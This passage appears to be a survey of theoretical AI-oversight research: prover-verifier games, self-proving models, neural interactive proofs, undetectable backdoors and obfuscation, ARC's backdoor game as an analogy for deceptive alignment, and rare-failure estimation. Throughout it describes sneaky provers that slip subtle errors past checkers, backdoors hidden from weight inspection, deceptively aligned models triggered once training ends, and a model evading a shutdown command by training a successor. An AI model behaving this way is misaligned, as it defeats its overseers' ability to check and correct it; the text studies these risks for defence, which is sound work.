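The guarantee in the first row assumes that the strategies available to the two players include a complete and sound system, and that training reaches the equilibrium. Working out how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues used the second arrangement in their experiments, updating the networks in turn, and then tested the result.

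In one task, each image was a 10 by 10 grid containing a small red or blue plus. The verifier had to identify the colour but could process only part of the image, and the prover could advise it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and tested it against two attacks. In the first they kept training the prover, and in the second they used a numerical optimiser to search directly for persuasive messages. The verifier's precision, which falls when it accepts false claims, was 1.0 under the first attack and 0.99 under the second. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover had zero precision under both. Apparently a verifier needs to be trained against provers that try to mislead it, at least on toy problems like this one.

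### Solutions that people can check in 45 seconds

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

The first experiment used no verifier, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

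The remedy was to train a prover and a much smaller verifier in rounds:

1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Reinforcement learning rewards it for correct solutions that convince the verifier in the first role, and for incorrect ones that convince the verifier in the second.
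3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

The success of training depended on the details of the reward. In the version that worked best, a solution that the verifier scores below the average for its problem receives −1. A solution scored above the average receives its margin over the average if it suits the prover's role, which means being correct for the helpful prover and incorrect for the sneaky one. Otherwise it loses that margin. Training went worse under an alternative reward that put correctness or incorrectness ahead of persuading the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

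The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training went well when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only on final answers, a gap known as the legibility tax.

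Training the prover against a small network made its solutions clearer to people, which is encouraging because nobody had trained it on human judgements of clarity. But the evidence covers only one kind of problem and one time limit. The method also needed known answers to label the solutions, and scalable oversight is mostly about tasks without known answers. The sneaky prover improved as well. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while the later ones were mostly sound with one subtle flaw, and the contractors caught fewer of the later ones. That last finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it is what we should expect from the method, since half the training rewards persuasive errors.

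Kirchner and colleagues suggested that developers might avoid the legibility tax by separating the model's reasoning from its proof. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops a version of this idea in which one model, the solver, is trained only to be correct, and another, the translator, turns its solution into a form that the verifier can check. The paper reports stable training without a legibility tax, and proves that the equilibria of the new game correspond exactly to translators that are faithful and checkable. A checkable translation can show that the answer is right, but a developer would still have to read the solver's original reasoning to learn how it reached that answer.

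### A checker that a person writes and proves sound

In all these games the verifier is itself a trained network, and nobody can list what it would accept. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train only the prover. A person writes the verifier V as an ordinary algorithm and proves that it is sound:

Pr[V accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s, for every question x, every wrong answer y and every prover P.

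The model itself has to meet a weaker standard, which only applies on average. It is β-self-proving if, on a question drawn at random from a given distribution, it convinces V that its answer is correct with probability at least β. Such a model must be right with probability at least β − s, because V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

If a model is right 90% of the time, its user can't tell whether a particular answer is among the wrong 10%. With a self-proving model, the user can run V on that answer and rely on the result, even if the question is quite unlike those in training.

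The researchers tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 252 and 198 it is 18. As proof, the model supplies two whole numbers, here 4 and −5, and the verifier checks that 18 divides both inputs and that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. A model that answered 6 couldn't prove it, because every such combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. If it answered 36, the verifier would reject the answer because 36 doesn't divide 198. No wrong answer has a valid proof, so s is zero.

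A small transformer with 6.3 million parameters learned the task for numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In the annotated version, the examples also include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the divisor and the two numbers in the proof. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training updates it only when the verifier accepts one. This works only if the verifier already accepts some of the model's proofs, so the researchers began with transcript learning.

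| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Because the verifier makes no mistakes, every answer with a valid proof is correct. After plain transcript learning, the remaining 38.5% of answers were correct but unproved, so a careful user would have to discard them. A poorly trained self-proving model is therefore less useful but not deceptive, whereas a poorly trained verifier in a prover-verifier game accepts false claims.

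Verifier feedback took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. The annotated models also proved answers that needed more steps of Euclid's algorithm than their examples had shown, so they had learned more than to copy the steps. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning reaches a nearly perfect self-proving model if the probability of reproducing the honest transcripts has a single smooth peak as the parameters vary. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition, and the researchers have no such theorem for verifier feedback. Each task also needed its own model.

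### Verifier feedback in large language models

This last training method closely resembles reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains large language models by rewarding them when a program accepts their output. Amit and colleagues write in a later version of their paper that RLVR implements their verifier feedback, with an added penalty for moving too far from the original model, and that it has spread to fields such as medicine and robotics. Their method is the standard policy-gradient algorithm with the verifier's decision as the reward, so the resemblance doesn't show that RLVR's success came from the theory of interactive proofs.

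RLVR also usually lacks the sound verifier that provides the guarantee, even though developers have adopted its reward at scale. The checking program typically compares the final answer with a stored one or runs code against a set of tests. A stored answer doesn't help a user with a new question, and faulty code can pass every test. Tasks such as formal mathematics are exceptions because a proof checker can run every time the model answers.

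A handwritten verifier needs an exact definition of a correct answer. This is Aaronson's difficulty again, and Chen and colleagues' protocols only partly overcome it.

### Longer conversations and zero knowledge

In the games and experiments so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier asks no questions. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the verifier hold a conversation with the prover and learn which questions to ask. They also showed that the link between equilibria and sound proof systems in the 2021 game fails when restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed.

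Their own protocol, nip, replaces the average loss with the worst-case loss, the highest probability of error on any single question. A verifier that is wrong about one question in a million gets the worst possible score on this measure, despite its excellent average. With this change, a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits first.

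| Protocol | Provers | Conversation | Problems covered in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game | one | one message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | two | one message | MA (like NP, but the verifier may toss coins) |
| Debate | two opponents | many rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | one | many rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | two that can't communicate | many rounds | NEXP (proofs may be exponentially long) |

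The two provers in mnip share a goal, and the verifier cross-examines them separately, much as police question suspects in different rooms.

A further variant adds two networks to train the prover to give zero-knowledge proofs. One is a second verifier, trained to extract extra information from the prover. The other is a simulator, which is given the right answer and trained to produce the same conversation without access to the prover. If the simulator succeeds, a weak system could have produced the whole conversation on its own. Training penalises the prover when the simulator fails. A company might use this to prove that its model's outputs are correct without giving customers material they could use to copy the model.

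In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten vertices each were isomorphic. The researchers chose graphs that it couldn't fully classify alone. With nip, the verifier learned to recognise valid cases almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. But the task suits nip unusually well, because the verifier can pick a vertex in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, whereas in the 2021 game it can't ask anything. In the zero-knowledge variant, the conversations tended to leak less information as the penalty on the prover increased.

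The second experiment was closer to real oversight. GPT-4o was the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its written specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every protocol outperformed a verifier trained alone, and the largest improvements, around 11%, came from nip and mnip.

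Much of that advantage may come from a weak baseline. Training kept only conversations in which the verifier had guessed right, so the lone verifier, which already tended to reject programs, learned to reject even more. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by sometimes replacing the verifier's guess with the true label, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the other protocols changed little. The correction did reduce the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts, most noticeably for debate.

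### Every prover, or only the ones that training found

Ten attempts with one trained prover come nowhere near testing the worst case, because soundness is a claim about every possible prover and training produces only a few. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages that are 100 pieces long. If a verifier wrongly accepted one in a billion of these, random tests would almost never reveal a mistake, but there would still be about 10⁴⁶¹ wrongly accepted messages for an optimiser to find.

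Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with newly trained sneaky provers to see how large this problem was. After the initial round, none of the three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Two kinds kept succeeding until the fourth round against verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size. These results show that deception became harder, but an attacker with more training steps or a new method might still succeed. The researchers' definition of soundness covers only provers of the same kind as the helpful one, which excludes more capable future models. Even with this limit, they acknowledge that they have no simple way to test a verifier against all sneaky provers.

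Hammond and Adam-Day identify two conditions under which low average error would be enough. The worst error in the training data must be close to the worst error anywhere, and training that minimises the average error must also come close to minimising the worst error in the data. Both conditions can hold when a problem is regular enough, but nobody has shown that they hold for language models judging code or contracts. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods are weaker than proofs in cryptography and shouldn't count as a guarantee of safety.

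A learned verifier can be proven sound in a much simpler setting. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) assumes a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The algorithm discards every candidate that rejects any of the correct reasoning examples it is given, then accepts new reasoning only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier is never discarded and rejects all faulty reasoning, so the algorithm can't accept a faulty argument, whoever wrote it.

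The algorithm needs a large number of examples because a single overcautious candidate is enough to block a correct argument. It has to eliminate nearly all such candidates, so the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the length of the list. Twenty yes-or-no settings already give about a million candidates, and each further setting doubles the number. A neural network has millions of parameters or more, so this method can't certify one. The assumption that the list contains a perfect verifier is also hard to justify for anything like human judgement.

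The checker can also be a person, who will sometimes make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives conditions under which the checking remains sound despite these mistakes. The person puts a series of checks to the model, rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it after enough passes. Suppose that, allowing for human error, a false claim passes each check with probability at most 1/2 and a true claim passes with probability 0.98. After five checks, the person accepts a false claim at most about 3.1% of the time and a true claim about 90% of the time. After ten, the figures are about 0.1% and 82%. The bound on accepting false claims holds for any strategy the model might use, provided that the limit of 1/2 applies to every check, regardless of what was said earlier.

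Someone has to justify that limit from the structure of the task. In the paper's example, an organiser checks randomly chosen entries in a conference schedule. A single wrong entry among 1,000 is as hard to find this way as the one bad clause in the long contract. Checking every entry would find it, but an organiser who mistakenly fails a good entry once in 1,000 checks would reject a perfect schedule 63% of the time. A second language model could check the entries instead, but its average accuracy wouldn't justify the limit, because the prover could exploit any consistent errors, such as a preference for long answers.

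This danger is greatest when a developer uses a learned verifier's score as the training reward. One of the attacks by Kirchner and colleagues was simply to reward a prover for convincing a frozen verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. When the attack succeeded, fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were still correct. A developer who trains a model this way on tasks with no known answers is accidentally running the same attack, and has no answer key with which to detect it.

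## Hidden behaviour in a network's weights and the limits set by obfuscation

A developer without an answer key still has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. If a model has learned to exploit its verifier or hides a harmful goal, the cause must be in the weights. But cryptographers have shown that reading a program's complete code can be almost no help in understanding it.

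An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code reveals as little as possible. In the best-studied kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them the rewritten code came from. For example, if one program adds up a list from the front and another from the back, a reader of the obfuscated code couldn't tell which program it came from. Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced the idea in 2001, and twenty years later Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

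Neural networks can compute essentially anything that circuits can, so inspecting a network's weights may in the worst case reveal no more than running it. Barak and colleagues proved that the code of some programs always reveals more than their behaviour does, so this worst case doesn't cover every network. But some questions are hard even without obfuscation. Aaronson points out that deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

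Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor in certain kinds of model so that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal it. Aaronson says other researchers have since found technical issues in that paper and that the situation needs more work. Ball and colleagues proved in 2025 that a filter separate from the model is also limited in what it can catch.

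Developers might want a hidden backdoor of their own. Aaronson imagines a secret shutdown command that the model couldn't find by examining its own weights. But a model might remove the command without finding it, for instance by training a successor without it. He therefore asks how to define a backdoor that a model can remove only by losing abilities that are useful to it.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

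A developer may be able to defend against a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one, by recognising the trigger when it arrives and stopping the model from acting on it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task as a game. The model is a function that outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class F, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

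1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an ordinary function f from F and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must answer differently from f on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and accepts or rejects.

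The defender wins by accepting the ordinary pair or rejecting the backdoored one. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time. As in Christiano's search for failure stories, one successful attack rules out a strategy.

The order of the moves is essential. Suppose each function in F returns 1 on exactly one of about a million inputs. The attacker chooses f before the trigger is picked at random, so f almost certainly returns 0 on the trigger. Only one function in F returns 1 there. The defender can therefore almost always win by rejecting whenever the output is 1.

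If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, the defender would be helpless. The attacker would take the function that answers 1 on the trigger as f and any other function as f*. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would then see a function with one special input, along with an input other than that one. The attacker would in effect be removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Letting the attacker choose the trigger freely causes the same problem, because the attacker could swap f and f*.

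Who wins depends on the class of functions and on how much computing the defender can do.

| Functions allowed | Defender's computing time | Can the defender win almost always? |
|---|---|---|
| Any class with VC dimension d | unlimited | Yes, if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d |
| Any efficiently learnable class | polynomial | Yes, for small enough ε |
| Decision trees of limited size, all inputs equally likely | about one run of the tree | Yes, for small enough ε |
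| Circuits of logarithmic depth | polynomial | Unknown |
| All circuits of polynomial size | polynomial | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

### Defence by learning the function again

The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label with zeros and ones in every possible way. Rules of the form "answer 1 above some cutoff" have dimension 1, because no such rule answers 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. A class with a higher dimension is more flexible and takes more examples to learn.

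Suppose the dimension is 10 and the backdoored function f* may differ from the original function f on one input in 100,000. The defender draws 20,000 random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The chance that the sample contains any input on which f and f* differ is at most 20%. If it contains none, all the labels match f, and a good learning method will be wrong about f on at most about one random input in 2,000. The attacker fixed f before the trigger was drawn at random, so the prediction on the trigger will usually match f's answer, which is the opposite of f*'s.

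The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so that predictions from clean samples outnumber those from contaminated ones. It rejects if most predictions differ from the function's actual output. With enough votes, this strategy wins at least 99.85% of the time in the example.

No strategy for the defender works well once ε reaches 1/d. The attacker can choose d inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, make them equally likely, and change the original function's output on only one of them. Since F contains a function for every labelling of these inputs, the altered function looks no more suspicious than the original.

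The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but an efficient one can replace it whenever the class is efficiently learnable, so efficient learnability implies efficient defendability. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to produce, with high probability, a function that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs.

The reverse is false, at least when programs have access to a random oracle. In a class of 2ⁿ completely random functions, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close to the original, yet no efficient algorithm can learn the class. Christiano and colleagues admit this example is contrived. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions would give an example that needs no oracle.

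### Defence by looking at how the answer arises

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. The defender only has to count the bits the tree read from the suspicious input, and rejects the input if there were too many.

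Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A leaf 30 questions deep receives one input in 2³⁰, so fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf that deep or deeper. Suppose also that f and f* may differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees also gets two different answers. For these inputs to be rare enough, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 60. The trigger was random when the attacker chose f, so its leaf in f is almost certainly less than 30 deep. Its leaf in f* must then be more than 30 deep, which reveals the backdoor.

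Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way a function computes its answer. They would like to find more of them, but an example by Thomas Read shows why this is hard. Let f be the formula "x₃₉ AND x₄₀". The formula

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND x₃₉) OR (x₃₉ AND x₄₀)

differs from f on a single input out of about a trillion. It looks suspicious, because the long first part is almost never true. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A defender who looks for gates doing something unusual would find nothing, unless it rewrote the formula first.

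Assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (which are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing at detecting a backdoor in polynomial-size circuits in general. The attacker's function depends on a secret key. The backdoored version differs from it only on the trigger, and the obfuscator hides the change. A defender with the original key could compute the correct answer on the trigger and spot the change immediately.

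### Why a backdoor resembles deceptive alignment

The researchers were mainly concerned that a model might be deceptively aligned even though nobody had sabotaged it. Such a model behaves well in training because it recognises that it is in training, and behaves badly once the signs of training disappear. The talk *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

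In the analogy, f is the model the developer wanted, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input that shows that training is over. The two models behave alike on nearly all the training data, as the game requires. The attacker represents the training process, which is treated as an enemy because nobody can guarantee what it will produce.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension, d, is similar to its number of parameters. If developers use training data roughly in proportion to that number, a model that misbehaved on much more than one input in d would do so repeatedly during training, and training would correct it. Any deception that survives should therefore be rare enough for a defender with unlimited computing to win.

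But that defence depends on the trigger being random, and a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about where it is. Training a new model from scratch would also probably produce deception again, for whatever reason it appeared the first time. Alignment Research Center researchers conclude that the strategy relies on the flaw in their analogy. Other ways of replacing a strange function with a more normal one have the same weakness, because training may favour deception if the reasoning behind it is simple and general. A mechanistic defence might do better, since whatever the model uses to detect that training is over should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs.

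The impossibility result exaggerates the danger in one respect, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cryptographic obfuscator. A trained network can still be obscure in a looser sense, and researchers don't understand most of what happens inside one. The defender in the game also can't see the training data or the model during training, although developers can. Hilton concludes in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that developers should examine both, since hidden behaviour first appears during training. The record of training might then serve as the secret key. Nobody has proved that it would be enough, and the Center proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation.

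### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

All these defences would be easier to build if unusual behaviour always left some sign in a network's structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a general principle of this kind, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

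The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates can all run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V for which both of these statements hold:

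- For every circuit C with property P, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no string π such that V(C, π) = 1.

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random shuffle. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten ones, and π could record this fact.

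The Center's first attempt used circuits with a single output bit and treated "always outputs 1" as the coincidence. That version was too easy because a verifier could check it without an explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. With ten output bits, we could still find a counterexample to P by trying inputs, but this soon takes too long as n grows.

The 99% figure makes the conjecture much weaker than it may look. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt this. With the 99% figure, V can accept a circuit whenever π points out any structure that could explain the property. Hilton's example is a circuit with unusual proportions of the different types of gate. A circuit that leaves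 its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has the property with probability about 37%, so V may accept all such circuits, although most of them lack it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under one further assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

Aaronson doubts the conjecture because of obfuscation. An obfuscated circuit can have property P without its code giving any hint why. He suspects that networks with such an unlikely property may normally have it for a completely inscrutable reason.

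This objection is strong, but it doesn't refute the conjecture. Obfuscated circuits might differ from random ones in some easily visible way, and V could then accept all of them without an explanation of how any of them works. In that case the conjecture would be true but wouldn't help anyone explain a network. The Alignment Research Center concedes that π need not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one. It also suspects that the conjecture, if true, is unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

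Reversible circuits may also be a poor guide to neural networks, for which the question makes sense only with a suitable activation function. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, derive a formula for how quickly outputs become alike with plain ReLU. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer of activations, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation continues towards 1, so it is no surprise if all the outputs avoid the bad region. They write that if the conjecture is false, we should expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models. The Center says it might change its research direction in that case.

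### Estimating rare failures without sampling

The Alignment Research Center's current programme starts from the difficulty of estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe. A developer can run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but a failure that happens once in a trillion inputs will almost never appear. The Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of the model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens exactly when three conditions all hold, each true on one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes only about three million in total.

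The matching sampling principle is the Center's belief that structural knowledge of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be a network design and θ its weights. The network reads a context c and an input x, and we want to know its average output over x. According to the principle, every design M has an estimator G, and all weights θ have an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

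- G(θ, π, c, ε) takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- On average over c, the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output over x, which is the error we would expect from 1/ε² random samples.
- G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take and must be as accurate as 10,000 samples. The context c prevents π from just containing the answer, because a short explanation can't contain the answers for every context. People wouldn't need to understand π, since only the estimator would use it, so it could be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable.

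The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its 2026 post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's own view, explains the idea as a rule never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. A deceptive model could exploit that assumption by behaving well on every input that a tester is likely to try.

The post's main example uses the Liouville function λ, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 for the rest. For example, λ(10) = +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the roughly one billion numbers up to 2³⁰.

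Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find that λ is +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480, so the values add up to 40. Ordinary sampling divides this sum by 1,000 and estimates the average at 0.04. The mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. The 1,000 checked values therefore don't affect how it treats the others, which it still counts as zero on average. Its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

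So the mechanistic estimator may also use random numbers, as long as it doesn't generalise from them. The accuracy of its estimate depends on the two assumptions. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages to zero in the long run. They haven't proved that its values are unrelated in the required sense, although this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. If that assumption were wrong, the estimate could be badly wrong too. The Center answers that there would then be a reason, and that π could contain it. This is the no-coincidence principle again, so Aaronson's doubt also applies. The reason might exist but be too well hidden for anyone to find.

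The clearest success so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate averages, variances and more complicated correlations layer by layer. It beats random sampling in theory and in tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, but these networks had random weights and were untrained. The Alignment Research Center has launched a contest with the company AIcrowd, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, that offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on the same kind of network.

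Results for trained networks are much weaker. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. Earlier, Hilton's team had tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models with one to four layers. Methods that analysed the models' internals did better than simple sampling, but the best estimates came from methods that only ran the models and searched for inputs likely to cause the rare output.

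### Watching the network while it trains

Obfuscation gives reason to fear that nobody could find a good explanation in finished weights, even if one exists. The Center therefore has a second version of its principle, called "train and explain". An explaining algorithm E runs alongside the training algorithm T, using the same random choices and taking at most a fixed multiple of T's time. Each time training adds some structure to the weights, E records it in π. If E takes as long as T, the developer pays twice as much for training, which the Center considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

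In this version the estimator doesn't check whether π is true, whereas the verifier in an interactive proof trusts nothing the prover sends. The Center thinks the estimator can skip this check because the explanation comes from the developer's own program, which had access to the training process, and not from the model. Some true facts would also have no short proof. For example, if T tried a huge number of random weights and kept the most unusual, E could report this but couldn't prove it briefly. The guarantee therefore depends on E working correctly even when training produces a model that would benefit from misleading it.

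Eric Neyman of the Center has asked how much of the training record E would have to keep. Here x is the training data and random choices, and f(x) is the trained model, which is much shorter. He asks whether there is always an efficient way to reduce x to a digest that is about as short as f(x) and still lets us calculate whatever we could calculate from x.

Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large secret primes p and q, and let the "model" be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N. Anyone who has x can also calculate the remainder of cˣ for other numbers c. The remainder of x after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest that would do as well. With p = 3 and q = 5, the digest of x = 1,003 is 3, and 2¹⁰⁰³ leaves the same remainder as 2³ when divided by 15, which is 8. But for large primes, nobody knows how to calculate that digest,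 or any other short one that works, without factoring N. If the example holds up, in some cases watching the training could help only if the developer kept far more information than the model contains.

### The missing parts of the programme

The Center hopes to combine these parts in one procedure. A program would monitor training and turn the structure it finds into an explanation, an estimator would use the explanation to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and further training would reduce that probability. According to the 2026 post, most of this doesn't exist yet. Its author says the researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimator. He expects that good toy examples would be a major advance, and says continued failure to find them would be a "huge red flag".

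Another difficulty is that the theorems so far assume inputs with a simple known distribution, while a chatbot receives whatever people type. A developer cannot deduce from a model's weights how often users ask for help with homework. The Alignment Research Center post therefore allows the developer to learn about the inputs from samples, on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to fool people but nothing has shaped the world to do so. That is reasonable for ordinary users, although some users choose their inputs to make a model misbehave. The researchers had spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem.

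They had put just as little work into what the model should be aligned to. The procedure needs a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or their effects on the world, even if that function is too slow to use in practice. One idea is to rely on what the user would decide later, with more knowledge, but the function must then distinguish between improving the world and persuading the user that it has improved. The Center's earlier proposal of a "catastrophe detector" built from other AI models has a similar weakness, since a more capable model could learn to fool the detector. Even an exact estimate of the detector's alarm rate would then be a poor guide to how often catastrophes happen.

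The Center has also largely set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, which is closer to the original game. This method would identify why a model usually performs well, then raise an alarm when the model appears to perform well on a particular input for a different reason, such as having hacked the cameras guarding the diamond. The post's author thinks this would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but he says he can't explain how it would work and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

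## Regret bounds as a definition of a reliable predictor

The Alignment Research Center hopes to predict a model's behaviour from its weights. Christiano's much earlier essay, *Online guarantees and AI control*, considers only how well a model performs. Many safety arguments have the form "if we had an AI system that did X well, we could build one that does Y well", where X might be prediction and Y might be following a user's wishes. Nobody can test such an argument until a good enough predictor exists, so the argument needs a definition of "well". Most people leave the term informal, but Christiano took a definition from online algorithms.

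He compares the predictor with a class of other strategies, such as all those a living human could carry out. The predictor is good if it does about as well as the best strategy in the class.

### Batch guarantees and online guarantees

Under a batch guarantee, a predictor trained on enough examples does almost as well, on average, as the best strategy on new examples from the same distribution. A spam filter trained on last year's mail would have this guarantee for mail of the same kind, but not once spammers change their methods. Christiano thinks the batch guarantee is more or less impossible to use rigorously, because the data a system receives in deployment normally differ from its training data.

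An online guarantee needs no such assumption. It requires the predictor to have small regret on any sequence of data, meaning that its total loss is close to that of the best fixed strategy in the class. Hedge, the weighting method described earlier, achieves this. Each of the N strategies starts with a weight of 1. After each round, Hedge multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the strategy's loss in that round and η is a small positive number.

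The proof keeps track of the total weight. When Hedge expects to lose a lot in a round, the strategies with most of the weight are doing badly, so the total weight shrinks quickly. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best strategy, which is e^(−ηL) if that strategy's total loss is L. Combining these two facts gives, for T rounds,

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

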